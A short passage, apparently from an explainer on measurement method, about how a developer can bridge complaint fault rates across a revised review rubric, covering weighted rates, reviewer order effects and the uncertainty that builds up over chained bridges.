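0.10 × 81.25% + 0.90 × 2.5% ≈ 10.4%

while the ratio predicts 8.5%. The new rubric would now find slightly more faults than the old one, because there are so many more complaints to which it can add a fault. Using the two rates instead of the ratio avoids this error, provided that the kinds of faults within the stratum stay similar.

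Reviewers shouldn't judge a complaint under both rubrics in one sitting, because they may try to make the verdicts consistent. Half can start with the old rubric and half with the new, with a few weeks between readings. It takes less time to have reviewers answer every factual question from both rubrics once and use software to derive the two verdicts from their answers. But questions that appear only in the new rubric may draw reviewers' attention to errors they would have missed using the old one, which would make the old rubric look stricter than it was.

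Bridges also become less reliable when a developer joins several together. If each of four revisions in a year had a ratio as uncertain as this one, the combined ratio would have a margin of about 17% in either direction. The developer can avoid this accumulated uncertainty by judging a sample from before the first revision directly under the latest rubric, but only if it still has the conversations and their logs.
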